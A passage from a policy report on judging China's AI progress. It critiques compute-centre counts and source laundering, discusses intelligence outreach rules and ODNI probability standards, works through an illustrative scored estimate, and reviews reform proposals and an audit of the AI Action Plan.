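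Most of that excess comes from how computing capacity was counted. Strider classed a whole site as operational once any part of it was running, and recorded the site's maximum planned capacity. Strider and SCSP expected many sites to take another five to ten years to reach full size. They also could not tell whether each owner was counting 16-bit or 32-bit operations. They suggest that if Beijing's target meant 32-bit operations, it would equal about 210 exaflops at 16 bits.

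| Sites counted, at full planned size | Capacity (exaflops) | Target (exaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 750 | 105 | 7.1 |
| Operational sites only | 350 | 105 | 3.3 |
| Operational sites, with the target converted to 16-bit | 350 | 210 | 1.7 |

Even the last ratio is doubtful, because subtracting the unfinished phases would lower it, and so would a realistic conversion. An H100 does 16-bit AI arithmetic about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, not twice as fast. Nobody could tell from these figures whether China had met its target.

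The 750 may also have been too low for all Chinese AI computing. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China's official total had reached 788 exaflops, at 16 bits, by June 2025. If that is right, the operational sites Strider counted held less than half of that total. Strider probably missed many data centres that big technology companies run for themselves and don't describe as AI computing centres.

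Working capacity can also stand idle. The Star's *Tech war* (October 2024) described a glut of Chinese AI data centres, with mismatched chips, weak demand and many sites far from the technology hubs. It cited a Chinese government research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processing power. That figure covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, so it is weak evidence of how busy the AI chips were.

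Strider and SCSP disclosed most of these problems, and their summary calls the 750 exaflops "projected". But outsiders would struggle to check the list. Strider recorded names and addresses where it could but published only regional totals and two case studies, so readers can't compare its sites with satellite images, and they have to email Strider for the sources. The number of centres with a known capacity is 184 in one passage and 170 in another, while the published breakdown adds up to 168.

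The military findings need similar care. Strider linked 88 of 856 organisations to the armed forces, the defence industry or American sanctions lists. The 856 include the owners' parent companies, and a company could count as linked merely by registering as a supplier to the Chinese army.

### How one source becomes several

The most widely repeated number from the report came from an analyst at a consultancy affiliated with China's industry ministry, who had said that China had begun or completed more than 250 AI computing centres by mid-2024. Strider and SCSP attributed the figure to a Chinese source, but in their summary they wrote "built or announced the intention to build" instead of "begun or completed".

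The attribution soon disappeared. Erwin (2025), in *New report details China's push to dominate artificial intelligence*, credited the figure to the report. iHLS's *China Accelerates AI Infrastructure Buildout* presented it as a finding by SCSP and Strider. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, the web page promoting the report, gives "over 250" with no source. All three rest on one Chinese analyst's statement, and someone who read them might not notice that Strider's own search had found 207.

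Deadlines make this more likely. The authors briefed defence reporters on the day of publication, before posting the report on their websites. In a transcript from the Defense Writers Group (2025), the moderator calls the report "extremely complicated and dense" and asks for the main points.

Expert opinion can circulate in the same way. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind in May 2025, the same range David Sacks had given on television in January. The report used test scores, users' ratings and experts' assessments. If some of those experts had taken their view from Sacks, the two estimates would not be fully independent. Recorded Future links to its sources, so a reader can investigate this, which is much harder with Strider's report.

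Congress relies on such work too. The House Select Committee used SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's chips but left out its qualifiers. In testimony at another hearing in April 2026, Chan cited Anthropic's accusations about distillation but usefully cautioned that copying could not fully explain Chinese progress.

Private analysts can correct themselves quickly. Epoch threw out its first power estimate for Microsoft's Wisconsin data centre, and ChinaTalk raised its smuggling estimate after the Supermicro indictment. Congress rarely reissues a report when an estimate quoted in it changes, so an official should look up the current estimate before using one that a committee has quoted.

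### Commercial and policy interests

Strider and SCSP advised companies to track Chinese tactics "in close to real-time" and to map their own ties to the Chinese state. Strider sells help with both, and its web page for the report ends by offering a product demonstration. The Washington Times (2025) noted that the report openly courted private companies. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but a firm that sells protection from China has little reason to publish a report saying the danger is small.

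AI companies have the best technical knowledge, but also some of the strongest interests in policy. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic gave a Senate committee an assessment of Chinese AI and recommendations for American policy. In Stanford FSI's 2026 interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, the host asked him how far ahead the Americans were. Anthropic's staff can compare Chinese models with models that outsiders have never seen, but Anthropic also wants tighter export controls.

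Think tanks can have a stake in a policy even when they sell nothing. In a hostile blog post, *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, Davis points out that prominent supporters of export controls from CSET's circle became advisers at the Commerce Department, and that Jason Matheny, a founder of CSET, went on to run RAND. It is hardly surprising that governments hire people who have studied the subject, since they need the expertise. Still, someone who helped design the controls may be slow to conclude that they have failed. An official could reasonably ask for a second opinion from an analyst who opposed the controls.

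### When publishing costs the source

An intelligence agency can keep a finding secret to protect its source, but a think tank has little influence unless it publishes. Schneider and Zhang (2023) of ChinaTalk, citing The Wall Street Journal, listed the American research that helped speed up China's restrictions on foreign access to databases. This research covered the Chinese army's purchases of chips, the mixing of civilian and military technology, and the recruitment of scientists abroad.

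Government analysts were affected too. The USCC had used Qichacha, a Chinese company database, in reports on China's space programme and its system for rating companies. In April 2023 Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number, and The China Project found that this made much of the US government's published work hard to verify. People were also at risk. BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* reported that Beijing had targeted the local offices of three consultancies, Bain, Mintz Group and Capvision, and had widened its anti-espionage law.

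The think tanks defended their work. In CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, a spokesperson called the loss of access "dismaying" but promised to continue. CSET researchers argued in Time magazine that their use of Chinese data had been responsible and that blocking it would backfire. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) warned that hostile governments are more likely to miscalculate when they know less about each other. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether a particular finding was worth losing a database that hundreds of other researchers used.

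Commercial firms have more reason to keep their sources secret. Datenna, which tracks 500,000 organisations with possible Chinese military links, told The Washington Times (2024) that it excels at knowing when and where to get information from behind China's restrictions. Secrecy helps Datenna keep its access but prevents outsiders from checking its results.

Publishing methods creates a similar trade-off, because the explanations that let other researchers find Epoch's mistakes also show Huawei what to hide. An analyst could publish a total and withhold the sites, but readers would have to take the total on trust, as they do with Strider's.

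### Asking American companies

An intelligence analyst can read SemiAnalysis without permission but may need approval to phone an engineer at an American AI company. According to The Cipher Brief, agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection", which requires strict review. The caution has good historical reasons. After Senate investigators exposed domestic spying in the 1970s, presidents restricted what agencies could collect about "US persons", a legal category that includes most American companies.

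ODNI's *Analytic Outreach* (2013), the directive on consulting outside experts, describes talking to them as an essential part of analysis and lets agencies pay them. But analysts have to protect Americans' privacy, manage security risks and coordinate in advance with colleagues whose work the contact might disrupt. They may not use outreach to ask an expert to collect information.

The boundary is hard to find in practice. An analyst could presumably ask an engineer whether a method in a DeepSeek paper would work on a larger model. Asking the engineer to find out from a former classmate how many chips DeepSeek has would clearly break the rule. Asking a company which Chinese laboratories use its service is a less clear case, and a cautious agency lawyer might well call it collection.

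The 2008 version of the directive warned that "unnecessary or unreasonable restrictions" could leave doubtful judgements unchallenged, but the 2013 version dropped that sentence. Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Tells Analysts to Establish Broader Outside Ties* (2008) identified another obstacle, which is that agencies shared little with outsiders. The CIA would not let the public see even unclassified, uncopyrighted publications from its Open Source Center, and experts have less reason to help an agency that gives them nothing in return.

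The best argument for loosening the rules is that the knowledge is outside government. In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, Amy Zegart recalls learning at a Stanford meeting, a couple of weeks after the DeepSeek panic, that none of the university's AI faculty had been surprised. They may have been speaking with hindsight, but the government could have found out what they expected with a few phone calls in December 2024.

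There are also good reasons to keep some review. A company that needs an export licence may feel unable to refuse a "voluntary" request. An agency's questions can reveal what it knows, and might give one company an advantage over its competitors. Frequent private contact would make it easier for Beijing to portray American AI companies as arms of American intelligence. Private advice is also harder to check for self-interest than a published report.

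Congress is considering more contact between intelligence agencies and AI companies, mainly to protect the American companies. Former officials told a House hearing in July 2026 that agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) proposed a three-year pilot in which the National Security Agency would share threat information with frontier developers. The committee also wanted fellowships for intelligence officers at technology companies, and faster clearances or one-time briefings for leading AI researchers. Companies could volunteer what they know about foreign attempts to copy their models, which would help estimators as well as security staff.

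The same bill would bar the use of one central intelligence budget to pay for joint analysis by non-profits that take money from foreign governments outside the Five Eyes. Epoch's work for Britain's ARIA would not disqualify it, but a similar contract with Japan might. The House version would require the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress how much money and how many staff go to open-source work, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Larger House reforms of open-source intelligence failed to become law the year before.

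Agencies could probably get most of the benefit from a modest change. They could let analysts discuss published papers and released models with American experts without prior approval, and still require approval for questions about customers, employees or anyone's contacts in China. In DeepSeek's case, conversations without prior approval would have been enough, because the paper that most impressed specialists had been public since the previous spring.

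## Turning the evidence into a judgement leaders can use

Leaders seldom have time to study conflicting evidence from satellite images, test scores and leaked transcripts. Analysts have to turn this evidence into a judgement, explain how sure they are, and deliver the judgement before leaders make the decision it is meant to inform.

### Combining findings that disagree

When two estimates differ, the reason for the difference is usually more useful than the average. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, for instance, disagree about chip smuggling mainly because Epoch assumed that the newest chips made up a larger share of those smuggled. An analyst who knows this can ask collectors which chips dealers are selling, and the answer would improve both estimates.

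Evidence is harder to combine when people disagree about what it means. A common method is to write down several hypotheses, in this case about how good China's best unreleased model is, and check each piece of evidence against all of them.

| Evidence | Little better than released models | Somewhat better, awaiting release | Secretly level with the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months after K3 | Fits poorly | Fits well | Fits |
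| Chinese companies questioned Claude through thousands of fake accounts | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Liang reportedly told investors that a data shortage was holding DeepSeek back | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| New data centres keep opening | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The data centres don't help anyone choose between the hypotheses, however impressive they might look in a briefing. The best-supported hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, which here is that China has a somewhat better model awaiting release. However, the evidence against a secret frontier model concerns only private companies and has almost no bearing on a state laboratory that works separately from them. An analyst who rules out such a laboratory is making an assumption and should say so.

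### Probability and confidence

American intelligence analysts must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that gives fixed meanings to words expressing probability.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
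| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's work on national estimates, explained in *Words of Estimative Probability* why such definitions matter. In 1951 Kent's board agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", then discovered that its members had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Kent thought analysts owed readers an exact judgement even if the Soviets had not yet made up their minds. The same applies to judging whether China will launch a crash AI programme, which Beijing may not have decided yet.

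Some practitioners dislike the scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief called it restrictive and cumbersome, and recalled debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the reader only needed to know it was "likely, and more than probable". But "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing on the official scale, so the remark is a good argument for printing the numbers too.

Confidence differs from probability because it describes how good the evidence is. Two analysts might both give a 60% chance that a Chinese company will match a certain American model by summer. If one has tested the company's last five models, another report would probably change that analyst's figure only slightly, but if the other has a single leaked document, the next report might move the figure to 20% or 90%. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence,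 since readers could confuse "high confidence" with "very likely".

Analysts also have to explain their confidence. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, used terms for confidence without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University. Two years later Congress required agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly.

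### A sample estimate

The following estimate is illustrative. The evidence resembles the public record on China, but the probabilities and the earlier estimate are invented.

> **Illustrative estimate, 1 December 2026**
>
> The rival's best unreleased model is likely (65%) to be two to six months behind the best American model on sale. It is unlikely (25%) to be further behind, and very unlikely (10%) to be closer or ahead. We have low confidence in this judgement because, although we have tested the rival's released models, we have no source who has used an unreleased one. We assume that no state laboratory is secretly training a better model than the companies have. If one is, the rival could be level with the United States or ahead. We would lower our estimate of the gap if a leading company cancelled a finished model's release without explanation, or if hackers showed skills that no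 released model has. We would raise it if the next two releases were disappointing. In June we estimated a gap of four to eight months. We have since lowered that estimate because the rival's newest models did better on unpublished tests. A company in the rival country is likely (75%) to release a model by 1 August 2027 that matches today's best American model on unpublished tests.

The range starts from the gap between released models, about three to eight months. If companies keep a finished model in-house for one to three months, the gap between unreleased models could be from zero (3 − 3) to seven months (8 − 1). The estimate treats the middle of that range as most probable, with some chance of a surprise on either side.

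We may never learn how good the secret model was, so the last paragraph adds a forecast that anyone can check. The forecast follows from the rest of the text, which gives a 75% chance (65% + 10%) that the gap is six months or less. Allowing two months for release puts the forecast date eight months away, assuming both countries keep improving at the same pace.

An agency can then calculate the forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. One result proves very little, but about fifteen of twenty forecasts made at 75% should come true. ODNI requires agencies to review their reports regularly, though its standards don't require them to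 keep scores like this.

### The March 2026 threat assessment

The agencies' main public judgement on Chinese AI, in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), is much less specific than the sample.

| Question | Illustrative estimate | March 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind is the rival? | Two to six months | Not stated, though China is the "most capable competitor" |
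| How probable is this? | 65% | No probability given |
| How confident are the analysts? | Low, with a reason | Not stated |
| How good are unreleased models? | The main subject | Not mentioned |
| What would change the judgement? | Three signs | Not stated |
| What does the rival want? | Not covered | To replace the United States as global AI leader by 2030 |

The 2030 date is easy to misread because it is the agencies' account of China's aim, and they do not estimate how likely China is to achieve it.

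Public documents can be more specific than this. In the same assessment, the agencies wrote that al-Qaeda probably has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, and that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. A classified version may contain an equally specific judgement on AI, since the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more detail in private. But protecting sources can't fully explain why the public version gives no figure for the gap between released models, because CAISI published one two months later.

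The wording also changed without explanation. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States by 2030, according to Dille, an editor at the news site MeriTalk. In 2026 they stated the aim without giving a probability. They may have become more confident, or they may only have shortened the sentence. Under ODNI's own standards, analysts should point out changes of judgement in recurring reports.

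The intelligence director's prepared statement to senators was even harder to interpret. Gabbard (2026) wrote that the widespread adoption of AI poses risks even if China "does completely overtake the U.S." The word "not" may be missing after "does", since the sentence makes more sense with it. As printed, the sentence could suggest that the agencies take seriously the possibility of China completely overtaking the U.S., which they don't say anywhere in the assessment.

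A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's analysis of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on the most pressing ones, including a crisis over Taiwan. By contrast, the AI passage contains hardly any hedging, but its claims are so general that almost nothing China did in the following year could have proved them wrong.

### Getting a warning to people who can act

Different people need different versions of a warning. The president needs the conclusion, the odds and the available choices in a few lines, while CAISI's testers need technical details. Hospitals and power companies need to know which weaknesses to fix, and their staff usually have no security clearance. The NSA, FBI and CISA published their September warning about distillation, which Townsend reported, so that AI companies could act on it, but this also let the Chinese companies read it.

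A good report can still arrive too late. ODNI tells analysts to keep track of their readers' schedules, and the writer in The Cipher Brief thought the best intelligence work was often an email or a phone call. That is probably right for urgent news about a model released that morning. But nobody can score a forecast made only in a phone call, so the analyst should write it down afterwards.

Outsiders know little about how an urgent warning about AI would reach leaders. The Federation of American Scientists lists separate intelligence directives on critical information and on the national warning system. The warning directive dates from 2006, and its public version is redacted.

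Leaders discount warnings partly because acting on them is expensive. The American phone companies that kept buying Huawei equipment after Congress's 2012 warning were mostly small and rural, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and other equipment would have cost them more. The committee found that low cost and near-frontier performance now attract businesses to Chinese AI models. A warning about those models will have more effect if it comes with an affordable alternative.

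A gap expressed in months can also mislead. Remler (2026) argued in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, that a growing American lead makes leaders complacent and a shrinking one makes them defeatist, though neither shows what Chinese models can do. A bank would learn more from hearing that Kimi K3 can sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company's network than from hearing that it is several months behind American models. Remler is right about defending networks, but officials who set export controls still need to know the gap, because preserving the American lead is one of the controls' purposes.

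### Pressure to reassure or alarm

Officials who want to show that their policy is working have reason to prefer estimates that show a comfortable American lead, while those seeking money or new powers may prefer estimates that show an alarming threat. Export controls create pressure in both directions, because opponents can cite a small gap as evidence that the controls have failed, and supporters can cite it as a reason to tighten them.

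Members of Congress often present evidence in alarming terms. The title of the press release for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) was that China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The committees did find that China was deliberately spreading open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it, but they also found that customers chose the models for price, performance and the freedom to modify them, which are ordinary business reasons.

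AI companies and their investors can gain from alarm too. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cites an investigation by the American magazine Wired into Build American AI, a non-profit accused of secretly paying for messages that stoked fear of China. The group is linked to a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. People's Daily is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, so it has a motive to make American warnings look paid for, but readers can check Wired's investigation.

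Political pressure can also lead agencies to leave a subject out. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that the agencies gave AI more space than in earlier years but said almost nothing about its use in disinformation and election interference. Intelligence chiefs had discussed both at length in 2024, and the Trump administration has since dismantled work against misinformation. This doesn't prove that anybody ordered the omission or altered the judgement on China. But analysts may conclude, without being told, that some findings are unwelcome.

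ODNI's standards forbid analysts from shaping a judgement to suit a policy, and its analytic ombuds hears complaints in confidence. Analysts at other agencies normally have to complain inside their own agency first, which could deter someone whose manager is applying the pressure. Dated, scored forecasts would give some extra protection, because an agency that kept reporting a comfortable lead and kept being surprised would have a poor score that its overseers could see.

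### Proposals for doing it better

The article in The Cipher Brief on the DeepSeek surprise proposed a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The center would grow out of a small ODNI office and have new authority to analyse intelligence from all sources, plan collection and deal with companies. The article also proposed that the National Intelligence Council brief Congress and the public every year on the most important technologies.

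A centre would at least make somebody clearly responsible, which the Action Plan did not. But the proposal also covers biotechnology, quantum computing, nuclear fusion and supply chains, so frontier AI might get only a few of the staff. An annual briefing would also quickly go out of date. In 2026, for example, Chinese companies released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within five months.

Another proposal, from a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a reserve of AI specialists with security clearances, because the government can't wait months to hire experts in a crisis. A reserve would cost less than permanent staff, but many of its members would work for companies with a stake in its conclusions, and they wouldn't know what normal activity looked like when they arrived. A small permanent team could track normal activity and call on the reserve when it needed help.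 GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 calling for deeper partnerships between security agencies and AI companies, so the government may already be getting more outside advice.

Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and to give officials any classified findings within 96 hours. Congress would provide $10 million to $20 million a year. By June 2026 the department had published three assessments, each weeks or months after the testers had finished. A deadline could reduce that delay.

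Three days is still very short for the testing itself. CAISI and UK AISI took a week to publish even a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking skills, and hurried testers are more likely to miss a model's best performance. Some Chinese companies also offer a model through their own service before they publish its weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. To meet the deadline in such cases, CAISI would have to send its secret test questions to the developer's computers. It could avoid this by publishing a quick result based on questions it was willing to reveal, then a full one once it had the weights, though neither would give warning before the release.

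AI itself might help with warning. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, studied its use in predicting wars, coups and similar events. They thought it most promising for tracking many indicators and for working out what might follow a sudden shock. They cited an AI company that had reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but concluded that no system could make such predictions reliably. Models have improved a great deal since they wrote in April 2025.

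Even with better models, the two main obstacles that Balakrishnan and colleagues found would remain: important events are rare, and individual leaders are hard to predict. Both apply strongly to a secret AGI programme. A system can learn from hundreds of past coups, but there are no earlier AGI crash programmes for it to study. AI tools would be more useful for reading Chinese papers and procurement notices every day and alerting an analyst to anything unusual. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as one more piece of evidence rather than a finished judgement, and warn that organising the agencies' data would be slow and expensive.

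### What the audit of the Action Plan shows

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) gives the status of the plan's 103 recommendations on 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete, judged by published documents or actions | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The total depends on how people divide up the plan. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* counts "more than 90" actions.

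The audit shows plenty of activity, but most of its evidence is guidance, requests for information, funding announcements and similar documents. The auditors acknowledged that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by publishing something. CAISI's tests of Chinese models therefore count as visible progress, but the auditors found no public record of how other agencies use the results.

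An audit of this kind can't show whether the agencies are following the plan's instruction to collect and share more intelligence on foreign frontier AI, and the auditors' text doesn't say how they classed that instruction. The plan, as reproduced by AGORA, also told the Pentagon to keep updating its comparisons of how far rival security agencies have adopted AI, and an audit might not be able to detect success there either. "Not publicly verifiable" could mean that officials finished the work in secret or that they never started it.

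The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations. For the intelligence instruction, the congressional intelligence committees could also, in private, ask for whatever the agencies had written about Z.ai and Moonshot before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, check who had received it and when, and compare the forecasts with the test results.
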